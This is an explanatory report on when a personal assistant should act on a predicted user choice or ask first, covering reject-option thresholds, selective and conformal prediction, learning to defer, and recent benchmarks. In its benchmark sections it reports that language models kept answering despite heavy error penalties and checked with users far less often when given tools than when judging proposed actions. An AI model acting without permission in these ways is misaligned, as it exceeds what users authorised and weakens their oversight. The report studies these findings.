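# When an assistant should act on its prediction of a user's choice and when it should ask: learning to defer, selective prediction and conformal guarantees

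## What is the assistant deciding when it acts or asks?

Here, a personal assistant is a program that handles recurring chores for one person, such as answering invitations, passing on data and buying things. Much of this work consists of small choices that the person would otherwise make herself. The assistant predicts what she would choose, then decides whether to act on that prediction or ask her first. Machine learning researchers have studied this decision for decades under several names, but mostly for systems with thousands of labelled cases and a steady stream of similar inputs, neither of which an assistant for one person usually has.

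Companies now sell, or at least preview, assistants for which this question is practical. In February 2026 Google announced a limited preview of background tasks on Android phones, initially for food, groceries and rides, and in August it described delegating tasks that take days or weeks. *Personal Agents*, AI Engineer's guide to the field, covers both announcements and notes that the February one described controls for monitoring and stopping the agent but included no measurements of how reliably the agent completes a task.

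### One user and forty decisions

Suppose an assistant answers meeting invitations for one user and can accept, decline, or propose another time. It has a record of 40 invitations that the user answered herself. It uses 20 of them to fit its predictor, learning which features of an invitation (the sender, the hour, how full the day already is) go with which answer. It keeps the other 20 as calibration data, which it uses only to set the rule for when to act. The split halves the data available for fitting, but the fitting cases would be a poor guide to when the predictor can be trusted, because a predictor nearly always does better on cases it learned from than on new ones.

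A supplier asks the user for an hour-long meeting on Thursday at four. The predictor returns the prediction "decline" with a confidence score of 0.85. A higher score means the assistant is surer, but the score need not be a true probability, so predictions scored 0.85 may not be right 85% of the time. The assistant acts if the score is at or above a threshold and asks otherwise. Here it declines the meeting if the threshold is 0.8 and asks the user if it is 0.9. Leaving the invitation untouched in her inbox also counts as asking, since she still has to decide.

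All of this assumes that the user has authorised the assistant to send answers in her name. AI Engineer rightly distinguishes a high score from permission, since knowing that someone prefers afternoon meetings does not authorise a program to send an invitation.

If the assistant acts wrongly, it gives an answer the user would not have given. Repairing the mistake may take only a one-line apology to a colleague, or the user may lose a client. A question takes her attention and sometimes keeps the sender waiting. The threshold for acting should therefore rise with the harm a mistake would do and fall with the burden of a question. These two quantities determine the best threshold, provided that the score really is a probability.

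Two rates describe a threshold's effect. The action rate is the share of all decisions that the assistant makes without asking. The error rate among actions is the share of decisions made without asking that the user would have made differently. Suppose the predictor gets 15 of the 20 calibration decisions right and its five mistakes mostly have low scores. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

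| Threshold | Actions out of 20 | Wrong actions | Action rate | Error rate among actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 3 | 80% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 35% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant makes one mistake in 20 invitations, but it acts on only 12 of them, so its error rate when it acts is one in 12. That second rate is more relevant to whether she can leave it alone. Both rates are uncertain because the sample is so small. One more wrong prediction among those 12 would have doubled the error rate to 17%, and making no mistakes in seven actions doesn't guarantee that the assistant will make none in the future. The error rate also treats all mistakes as equal, so a missed lunch counts as much as a missed job interview.

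The literature uses "coverage" for two different things. In selective prediction, it means the action rate. In conformal prediction, it means the probability that a list of options contains the right one, which this report calls set coverage. An assistant with 90% coverage in the first sense answers nine out of ten invitations by itself, though it may answer them badly. With 90% set coverage, its lists include the user's choice nine times out of ten, but it may still have to ask her about nearly everything because the lists are too long to act on.

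### Thresholds in the assistants of the 1990s

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes an assistant very close to this example, built at the MIT Media Lab. It observed how its user answered invitations and predicted whether she would accept, decline, ask for another time or attend part of the meeting. It stored each situation as 32 details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings and her schedule, together with what she did. For a new invitation, it found the five most similar stored situations and predicted the answer with the most support among them.

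The agent computed its confidence score from the same five neighbours. It divided the distance to the nearest situation with the predicted answer by the number of neighbours that shared that answer, did the same for the nearest situation with a different answer, and subtracted the ratio of the first result to the second from one. It then scaled the score down if some of the five neighbours were too far away to count. For example, if the agent predicts acceptance from four acceptances, the nearest at distance 2, and one refusal at distance 6, the ratio is 0.5 to 6 and the score is 0.92. The score is a sensible measure of how clear-cut the case looks, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the prediction has a 92% chance of being right.

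*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent with two confidence thresholds that the user can set. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent shows her its suggestion. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and logs the action in a report she can inspect. She can set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so she can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Kozierok and Maes also imagine a user who lets the agent act only when a meeting is far enough away to leave time to correct a mistake.

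To help the user set the thresholds, the MIT system gave her a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, plotted by confidence. She could then pick a level that excluded most of the wrong ones. This is the idea of calibration data, applied by eye. The published evidence for it is thin. Kozierok and Maes tested the agents on simulated people (a professor, her director and six students) whose replies followed from characteristics the researchers had assigned to them. The researchers left the first five predictions off the plots because they considered them essentially random. The seven agents came to be mostly right, with high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real users to slow the learning.

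In July 1994, Communications of the ACM published Maes's *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* and Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues' *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, which reported on a calendar assistant from Carnegie Mellon University. According to Kozierok and Maes, an earlier version predicted a meeting's location, duration and day of the week, using a decision tree and a neural network in competition. According to AI Engineer, the 1994 system suggested values for an appointment's fields and treated each user correction as a new example to learn from. For instance, it could learn from a user changing a proposed 60 minutes to 30. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* drew on about five user-years of experience among a handful of people, so it is the better evidence about real calendars, though only for an assistant that suggests values and not for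 one that acts alone.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a system that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it was intermediate, and if it was high, opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Horvitz derived the two probability thresholds from the value of each possible outcome, and users could either state those values or set the thresholds directly.

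He also considered timing when weighing the drawbacks of asking a question. Measurements from several users showed that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer on those messages. Its wrong guesses were less serious than wrongly declining a meeting, because the user could close an unwanted draft before anyone else received it.

### What four lines of research add

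A user of the MIT agent who set the "do-it" threshold to 0.8 had a graph but no estimate of how many wrong actions to expect. Four bodies of work, one older than these assistants, address parts of that problem.

The reject option, the oldest of these approaches, lets a classifier withhold an answer and assigns a loss to doing so. For the invitations, asking becomes a fourth option alongside accepting, declining and proposing another time, and the assistant picks the option with the lowest expected loss. The user, or whoever builds the assistant, has to set the losses, and the probabilities have to be calibrated.

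Selective prediction uses two rates, how often the assistant acts and how often those actions are wrong, without assigning penalties to wrong actions or questions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes it as a setting in which models abstain when their confidence is low. If a user tolerates one wrong action in 20, the method looks for the confidence threshold that gives the highest action rate within that limit. The result depends on whether the score ranks right predictions above wrong ones. Rabanser stresses that calibration, which makes scores match observed frequencies, cannot by itself repair a bad ordering. If the assistant gives its worst guesses its highest scores, relabelling 0.9 as 0.6 still leaves those guesses ranked highest.

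Learning to defer accounts for how well the person who receives the question is likely to answer it. For example, a system that reads medical scans might pass some to a radiologist, who also makes mistakes, but different ones. The system should hand over a scan when the radiologist is likely to do better, not simply when it is unsure, because deferring helps little on scans that both read badly. These methods therefore learn from records of the expert's answers as well as from the correct answers.

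Conformal prediction replaces the single guess with a prediction set, a group of options built to contain the user's choice with a stated probability. The set for an invitation might contain only "decline", or both "accept" and "propose another time". A natural rule is to act when the set contains one option and ask otherwise. The calibration data determine how large the sets must be. The method works with any predictor, but a poor one needs larger sets.

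The conformal guarantee requires the 20 calibration decisions and the next one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 21 decisions was equally likely. If they were written on undated cards and shuffled, nothing on the cards would help anyone guess which decision came last. Independent draws from a source that never changes are exchangeable. So are playing cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The decisions of a user who started a new job last week are not, because the one that mentions the new manager is obviously the latest. When exchangeability holds, the next decision is as likely as any of the other 20 to be the oddest.

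Even then the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration samples and cases, and also over users if their data are pooled. With a 90% guarantee, the lists can still miss her choice for half of her evening invitations, if evenings are rare and the other lists make up for it. An unlucky set of 20 calibration decisions can also leave her with less than 90% coverage until someone recalibrates.

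### Why a single user is a special case

For the invitations, the label is the user's own choice, with no other standard to check it against, whereas in the usual setting it is a fact about the world, such as a tumour that a biopsy confirms. If she would accept the supplier's meeting on Monday but decline it on a Friday when she is tired, both answers are correct when she gives them, and a predictor without information about her mood cannot get its error rate below a certain level. The way the assistant asks can also affect the label. The MIT agent recorded an accepted suggestion as if the user had decided independently, yet AI Engineer notes that people often take the first adequate option because looking further is a nuisance. If the assistant acts and she does not object, that is even weaker evidence of what she would choose, because she may not have noticed.

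The user is also the expert who receives the question. This makes deferral simpler in one respect, because her considered answer is right by definition. But the assistant was supposed to save her attention, and every question uses some of it. An assistant that asks about everything takes no wrong actions but is nearly useless. Frequent prompts may also teach her to approve without reading, and then her answers are no longer reliable labels.

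The assistant also has much less data than LookOut had. Microsoft initially trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to answer a yes-or-no question. The user in the example has made 40 decisions, each with three possible answers. Only 20 of those decisions are left for calibration, and if "propose another time" is her rarest answer, they may include just two or three instances of it. The assistant will get more data only as she responds to new invitations.

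The user's life changes, and with it the requests that arrive, how she answers them, or both. This is called distribution shift. A promotion brings invitations from people she never used to meet, or a new baby changes her answer to the same eight o'clock call. A single surprising refusal could mark a lasting change or a one-off exception, or the assistant may have been wrong about her all along. Kozierok and Maes saw this problem at a university, where timetables change every term, and capped the agent's memory so that old habits would drop out. They also planned to test fading old examples gradually and to let the user declare that some of her recent behaviour would be a poor guide to the future. An assistant with a long record can discard old examples and still have enough data. If this one drops the older half of its 40 decisions, it has 20 left for fitting and calibration together.

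## How sure should the assistant be before it acts?

Set aside for now how little data the assistant has, and suppose it knows the probability p that its predicted answer is the one the user would give. A wrong answer costs her L, a question costs her c, and a right answer costs her nothing. If the assistant acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the loss is c whatever happens. Acting is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)L ≤ c, which rearranges to

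p ≥ 1 − c/L.

The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). With c = 1 and L = 20, the assistant should act only if it is at least 95% sure. With L = 2, 50% is enough. If L is smaller than c, the threshold is negative and the assistant should never ask, because even a certain mistake would bother her less than the question. The most likely of three possible answers always has a probability of at least one third, so with three answers the assistant always acts once L is 1.5c or less.

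The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to c, so the user need not put a price on a lost client. She can instead say how many needless questions she would accept to avoid one such mistake. If she says 20, the threshold is 0.95. Even that number may be hard to give, because a lost client and an interrupted afternoon are different kinds of loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the losses from errors and rejections are sometimes measured in different units. They also prove that setting a maximum error rate or a minimum action rate leads to the same kind of rule, though the user then has to find the threshold from data.

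Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which gives the share of cases the system would decline to answer at each threshold. The assistant can therefore forecast its own mistakes without anyone checking its answers. If it acts on 12 invitations with an average p of 0.97, it should expect 0.36 wrong answers. This forecast is only as good as the probabilities. The derivation also assumes that the user's own answer is right. If she might answer wrongly, the expected loss from her mistakes should be added to the loss from asking.

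### When some mistakes cost more than others

Calendar errors are rarely equally bad, although Chow gave every error the same loss. Suppose that accepting a meeting the user would have refused has a loss of 4, because she has to make an awkward cancellation, and that declining one she wanted has a loss of 20, because she may lose a client. Asking still has a loss of 1. For simplicity, assume there are only two answers, and let q be the probability that she would accept. Accepting then has an expected loss of 4(1 − q), and declining has one of 20q. The assistant should accept if q is at least 0.75, decline if q is at most 0.05, and ask in between, so it must be 95% sure before it declines but only 75% sure before it accepts.

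If the cost of a question rises to c = 3, the assistant should accept as soon as q reaches 0.25, even though she would refuse three out of four such invitations. Accepting all four leads to three cancellations at a total cost of 12, whereas declining all four loses one client at a cost of 20.

The general rule, which Franc and colleagues set out, is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, or ask if that loss exceeds c. For the supplier's meeting on Thursday, the predictor returned "decline" at 0.85. If that score is a true probability, every other answer would be wrong at least 85% of the time, so the assistant should either decline or ask. If the remaining 15% is all on "propose another time", and a refusal in that case has a loss of 5 because the supplier will probably try again, declining has an expected loss of 0.75 and the assistant should decline. If the 15% is all on "accept",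 the expected loss of declining is 3 and the assistant should ask.

The confidence score is the same in both cases, so when some mistakes are worse than others, the assistant needs a probability for each answer, not just the most likely one. The MIT agent's separate thresholds partly addressed this by letting a user require more confidence for refusals than for acceptances, but they didn't account for which other answer she might have given.

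### Acting, asking or doing nothing

If the assistant does nothing about an invitation, that counts as asking the user. When it considers doing something nobody has requested, such as opening a calendar or reordering groceries, it can act, ask or stay silent.

Horvitz started from the choice between acting and staying silent. There are four outcomes, because the user has a certain goal (for LookOut, scheduling something) or not and the system acts or not, and Horvitz gave each a utility between zero and one. Let h be the utility lost by acting when she does not have the goal, and b the utility gained by acting when she does. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are equal at

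p* = h / (h + b),

and the system should act above that point. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the same threshold for deciding whether to trust a language model's output, and note that the four utilities reduce to a single number, since only the proportion between h and b counts. Chow's rule is the case in which the alternative to acting is a question. Compared with asking, a wrong action then loses L − c and a right one saves c, which gives (L − c)/L, or 1 − c/L.

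Users could click LookOut's icon on the Windows taskbar to call it up when it had missed that they wanted help. This lowered b, which justified a higher threshold for acting unasked.

Horvitz derived LookOut's two thresholds by adding the option of asking the user to this comparison and giving it its own utilities. Neither threshold is fixed. According to Horvitz, the utility of an unwanted action can depend on what the user is attending to and how much room she has on her screen. The table below uses invented utilities to show the effect. A wanted action is worth 1 throughout. Doing nothing is worth 1 if she doesn't want to schedule anything and 0.3 if she does, since she must then open the calendar herself. Asking is worth the same in both cases.

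| The user's situation | Value of an unwanted action | Value of a question | Do nothing below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Busy, and resents unwanted windows | 0 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Busy, and resents questions as well | 0 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The system asks when its confidence falls between the two thresholds. If a busy user minds only unwanted windows, the system should be surer before it opens a window. If she also minds questions, the range in which it asks shrinks from both ends, and the threshold for acting ends up lower than when she isn't busy.

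This second effect is the main one for the assistant that answers invitations, because a question interrupts her, while a refusal sent in her name doesn't disturb her when it goes out. If her busy afternoon raises c from 1 to 4 while L stays at 20, Chow's threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80, and the assistant takes more risks with her clients. The lower threshold is right only if the assistant must decide at once. Horvitz advised designers to weigh the benefit of waiting for a less distracting moment, and if the supplier can wait until six o'clock, a question then will disturb her little more than it did in the morning.

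### PRISM and the timing of unrequested help

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply the same reasoning to a language model that watches someone work and may offer help. Their system estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that she would accept an offer. It makes the offer if

p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of failing to help when she needed it. With C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 2, an offer requires an acceptance probability of 0.33 if she certainly needs help, 0.50 if the need is an even chance, and 0.83 if it is only 10%. When the estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the system runs a slower round of reasoning before it decides. This is a useful addition to the choice between acting and asking, since thinking for longer costs the user no attention.

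Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples selected with the help of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 recorded stretches of activity from ProactiveBench, a benchmark covering coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether help was needed and likely to be welcome. Their verdict matched the majority of seven volunteers on 89% of a sample of 229 events.

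PRISM caught 98.9% of the occasions for help, and 22.9% of its offers were false alarms. An earlier model trained on the same benchmark caught every occasion, but 50.2% of its offers were false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 by itself had a false-alarm rate of 27.6%. It was also one of the three judges, but human experts found a similar gap between PRISM and DeepSeek-R1, 25.9% against 29.7%. The paper's summary reports a 22.78% reduction in false alarms, but its results table shows a drop of 27 percentage points, from 50.2% to 22.9%.

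In a separate comparison, running the slower reasoning on about 11% of cases reduced false alarms from 28.9% to 21.2% and added 20 milliseconds to the slowest responses. Running it on every case was slower and reduced false alarms only to 24.8%.

An appendix gives a different version of the formula, p(need) × C_FN / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN), and describes it as the default in the code. This version makes the threshold rise with need, when it should fall. At the costs used above, it would require an acceptance probability of 0.67 from a user who certainly needs help and only 0.17 from one who almost certainly doesn't. Yet the system responded to costs as the original formula predicts. When Fu and colleagues raised the cost of false alarms relative to missed help, the false-alarm rate fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, and the share of occasions needing help that the system caught fell from 100% to 89.6%.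 It is unclear which version produced the main results, so they are better evidence for the trained system as a whole than for its threshold.

PRISM also only makes offers, and the user can ignore a bad one, so its interventions are closer to questions than to actions. A 23% false-alarm rate may be tolerable in a program that makes suggestions, but with L = 20 it would be far too high for one that sends refusals to clients.

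### If 0.95 is really 0.85

All these thresholds assume that the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose L is 20 and the assistant gives its prediction a probability of 0.95, so it acts and expects a loss of 1. If predictions with that score are right only 85% of the time, the expected loss from acting is 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with 1 for asking, and the user would be better off if the assistant always asked in these cases.

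Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If the assistant states 0.90 when the true figure is 0.98, it asks and loses 1, when acting would have lost 0.4 on average. When L is 2, an assistant that states 0.95 when the true figure is 0.85 still makes the right choice, because both are well above the threshold of 0.5. Calibration matters most when mistakes do the most harm, and twenty calibration decisions are too few to check it well. An assistant that is right 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in 20 decisions, which would make it look right at least 95% of the time.

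Fu and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their need-dependent threshold to the original Qwen3-8B, before any training or calibration. It caught 72% of the occasions for help, and 31.7% of its offers were false alarms. A fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92%, and 28.2% of its offers were false alarms. The need-dependent threshold relied more heavily on the model's probabilities, so errors in them affected it more. On the trained model, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data, reduced false alarms from 25.2% to 22.9%.

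The probability a language model gives to its own output is often a poor guide to whether that output is correct. Subramani and colleagues tested six models on choosing and filling in calls to software tools, which is much of what an assistant does. By their measure, the models' raw confidence had an average calibration error of 0.22. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations reduced the error to between 0.03 and 0.07, but developers who use a model through an online service usually cannot see its activations.

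Low calibration error isn't enough either. An assistant that is right 75% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but at L = 20 it asks about everything. Subramani and colleagues therefore also scored how well each estimator separated outputs worth trusting from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two simpler estimators had a calibration error of just 0.02 but scored 0.78, while the activation-based ones scored between 0.83 and 0.88.

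Another common way to score confidence is to sample several answers from a model and measure how far they agree. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that small models of three to eight billion parameters sometimes give the same wrong answer every time. On biomedical questions, they used separate data to tune one model's threshold for answering to strict error targets, but the error rate among its answers was still well above those targets. Adding a classifier trained to recognise correct answers brought the error rate closer to them. An assistant that predicts "decline" ten times out of ten may likewise be repeating the same mistake about the user. It is an open question how far this applies to larger models, which Phillips and colleagues did not test.

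*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. On remote-sensing images, separate thresholds for each class gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections. An assistant that overestimates how likely the user is to choose "accept" could use a stricter threshold for that answer alone. However, two or three past examples of her rarest answer give little basis for setting its threshold.

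### Do language models apply such a rule unaided?

A developer could skip the formula, tell a language model how bad a mistake would be, and let it decide when to ask. In January, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a close version of this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave ten models exam questions and told them the scoring: one point for a right answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one, and zero for abstaining. The best policy is to answer when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with c = 1 and L = 1 + λ because, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a mistake loses 1 + λ. At a penalty of 19, the threshold is 0.95.

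As the penalty rose to 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 and above.

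Wang and colleagues are too generous about the hardest questions when they conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. All ten models still scored below zero on these questions with the formula applied, while a model that always abstained would have scored zero. Their confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated 91% on average, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 6 points and a clearly positive score, which the formula raised slightly. The study is only indirect evidence about today's assistants because the models all date from 2025 and exam questions have one right answer for everybody.

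*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is closer to an assistant's work and tests newer models. It was published in October and has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios form 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the user can undo it, or whether other people will see it. The study ran ten models five times on every scenario.

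Higher stakes and irreversible actions both raise L, so a model that followed Chow's rule should act less often when either is present. Most models did, but by different amounts. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that did not respond to stakes, agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to stakes shrank from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 65 to 100.

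The wording of the question also affected how often the models acted. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, and the share of trials in which a model acted shifted by up to 4 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Pochampally then turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks. The models no longer saw a proposed action and instead had simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions.

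| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

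The cause of the drop is unknown because the tool version changed three things at once. The models had to construct the action themselves, they answered in a different format, and they saw no mention of permission. A lower rate is not necessarily worse, since some questions in the judging version may have been unnecessary. But a developer who tests an assistant by asking it what it would do will probably overestimate how often it will check with the user.

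The models did much better with written rules. When Pochampally gave three of them rules that settled each case, their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97% and 100%. This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found, because a rule such as "ask before deleting anything permanently" depends only on facts available to the model, whereas a penalty requires the model to estimate its own chance of error and compare that with a threshold. On this evidence, a developer should write down the cases in which the assistant must always ask, and leave the comparison with the threshold to ordinary code outside the model.

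DelegationBench can't show whether a model asks at the right moments for a particular person. Its reference answers come from three computer science students, who were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the other seven. The scenarios are invented, and the labels reflect what the annotators thought reasonable in general. For example, when the user had not requested the action, every model acted at least 78 percentage points less often, but a majority of the annotators would still have acted in 8 of the 12 cases. If an assistant moves a clashing meeting when the user asked only for a list of conflicts, some users may be glad and others furious. Their values of L for that action differ, and an assistant can learn a user's value only from that user.

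## What changes when the expert it defers to is the user?

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every question, which is reasonable if whoever answers is always right. Learning to defer began as a way to account for experts, such as doctors and judges, who are sometimes wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed it for a model that either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker it does not control.

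Since the model and the expert make different mistakes, the loss should depend on who decides. Let h be the model's answer to a case x, M the expert's answer and Y the right one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system as

P(the system predicts and h ≠ Y) + P(the system defers and M ≠ Y).

To minimise it, the model should predict the most probable answer, and the system should defer when

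P(M = Y | x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the model is 85% sure about a scan, it should hand it over to a radiologist who reads such scans correctly 90% of the time, but not to one who manages only 80%.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, a developer could estimate the two probabilities separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong with a simple model. Their example has two groups of cases. The expert is always right on the larger group, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. If the developer trains the model alone, the line is a compromise between the groups and doesn't separate the answers in either. Training the model together with the deferral rule avoids this, because the rule can send the larger group to the expert and the model can fit the smaller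 one, where a straight line works well.

### The surrogate loss and what consistency means

An error count is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to a model usually alters none of its decisions and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it. Developers minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats deferring as one more class. For K possible answers, the model produces K + 1 scores, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into positive shares s that add up to one. The loss on a case whose right answer is y is

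−log s(y) − 1[M = y] log s(defer),

where 1[M = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a larger share for the right answer. The second rewards a larger share for deferring, but only on cases the expert got right.

The average value of this surrogate loss is lowest when each answer's share is P(Y = y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)) and the share for deferring is P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)). For the 85% model and the 90% radiologist, the shares are 0.45 for the model's best answer and 0.47 for deferring, so the system defers. The largest share always goes to the choice most likely to be right, so if a developer could choose among all possible functions, minimising the surrogate would also minimise the true error rate, a property called Bayes-consistency.

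In practice, developers choose from a limited family of functions, such as linear ones. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a problem that a linear predictor and a linear deferral rule can solve together without a single mistake. None of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair. When the expert is right, the older loss rewards two shares that compete with each other, so it cannot fall below 2 log 2, or about 1.39, even if predicting and deferring would both be correct. Mozannar and colleagues add the shares together first:

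−2 log( s(y) + 1[M = y] s(defer) ).

Either choice can now bring the loss to zero. For many families, including linear ones, this loss has realizable consistency, which means that if some pair in the family makes no mistakes, minimising the loss within the family finds such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether the loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to systems with several experts.

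Both properties describe what happens when the developer knows the expected loss exactly, which would take unlimited data. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* that consistency does not determine how efficiently a method uses its data, and that consistent losses can still underfit. A developer with 20 decisions for fitting has a reason to prefer a consistent loss, but consistency is weak evidence of how well the resulting assistant will work.

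### If the user's answer is right by definition

If the user is the expert and the right choice is defined as whatever she answers, then M = Y every time and P(M = Y | x) = 1. No prediction can be more likely to be right than that, so the best rule is always to ask. The first surrogate leads to the same result, because the share for asking is one half and every other share is half of a probability. The newer loss falls to zero if the assistant asks about everything. A developer who applied learning to defer to the invitations without changing it would build an assistant that forwards them all.

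The missing ingredient is a fee for asking. In the notation of Chow's rule, the expected losses are

acting: (1 − p)L

asking: c + P(M ≠ Y | x)L.

If the user is never wrong, the second term of the asking loss is zero, and comparing the two losses gives Chow's threshold again, p ≥ 1 − c/L. Madras and colleagues proved more generally that learning to defer and the reject option have the same objective if the decision-maker has the same loss on every case and the penalty for deferring is adjusted by that constant. A user who is always right meets the first condition because her loss is always zero.

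The surrogate also reduces to the threshold. Divide all losses by L, so that a wrong action costs 1 and a question costs c/L. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each choice by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. That gives the right answer a weight of 1, a wrong answer 0 and asking 1 − c/L. With c = 1 and L = 20, the loss is

−log s(y) − 0.95 log s(ask).

When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's share is proportional to its probability and the share for asking is proportional to 0.95, so the assistant asks unless one answer has a probability above 0.95. The developer gains nothing from recording the expert's mistakes, because the user makes none.

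Training the predictor and the rule together could still help, since a simple predictor doesn't have to fit invitations that the assistant will ask about anyway. Mao and colleagues (2024) say that joint training has outperformed rules based on confidence alone. But 20 decisions are few for fitting a predictor, let alone for also learning which invitations it can ignore.

### When her answer can be wrong

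The reduction fails if the assistant is aiming at something other than the answer she gives when asked. She might answer from her phone without noticing the date, or accept a meeting that she would decline if she thought about it for a minute. Let q be the probability that her answer differs from the choice the assistant is aiming at, and suppose that her mistakes cost as much as the assistant's. Asking then has an expected loss of c + qL, and acting is at least as good when

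(1 − p)L ≤ c + qL, or p ≥ 1 − q − c/L.

With q = 0.05, c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. An assistant that is 92% sure should now act, because its expected loss is 1.6 if it acts and 2 if it asks. The formulation in Mao and colleagues' 2024 paper allows for this case, since the loss for deferring can combine the expert's error with a fixed penalty.

The value of q can vary between questions. If she gets 20% of her answers wrong late at night, the threshold at that hour is 0.75, so an assistant that is 80% sure should act rather than ask her. But if the sender can wait until morning, when q is back to 0.05, asking in the morning has an expected loss of 2, compared with 4 for acting at once.

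The formula also assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. They won't be if the assistant asks "Shall I decline?" and she sometimes approves without reading. Suppose she does so with probability a and otherwise answers correctly. Asking then has an expected loss of c + a(1 − p)L, and the threshold is 1 − c/((1 − a)L). If she approves half the questions unread, the threshold falls to 0.90, because a question she doesn't read can't catch a mistake. It would be better to ask what she wants to do about Thursday at four without showing the prediction, although she would have to think a little more, which raises c. Mozannar and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on a model's wrong suggestions when it gives them a second opinion, and they favour systems in which either the model or the person decides.

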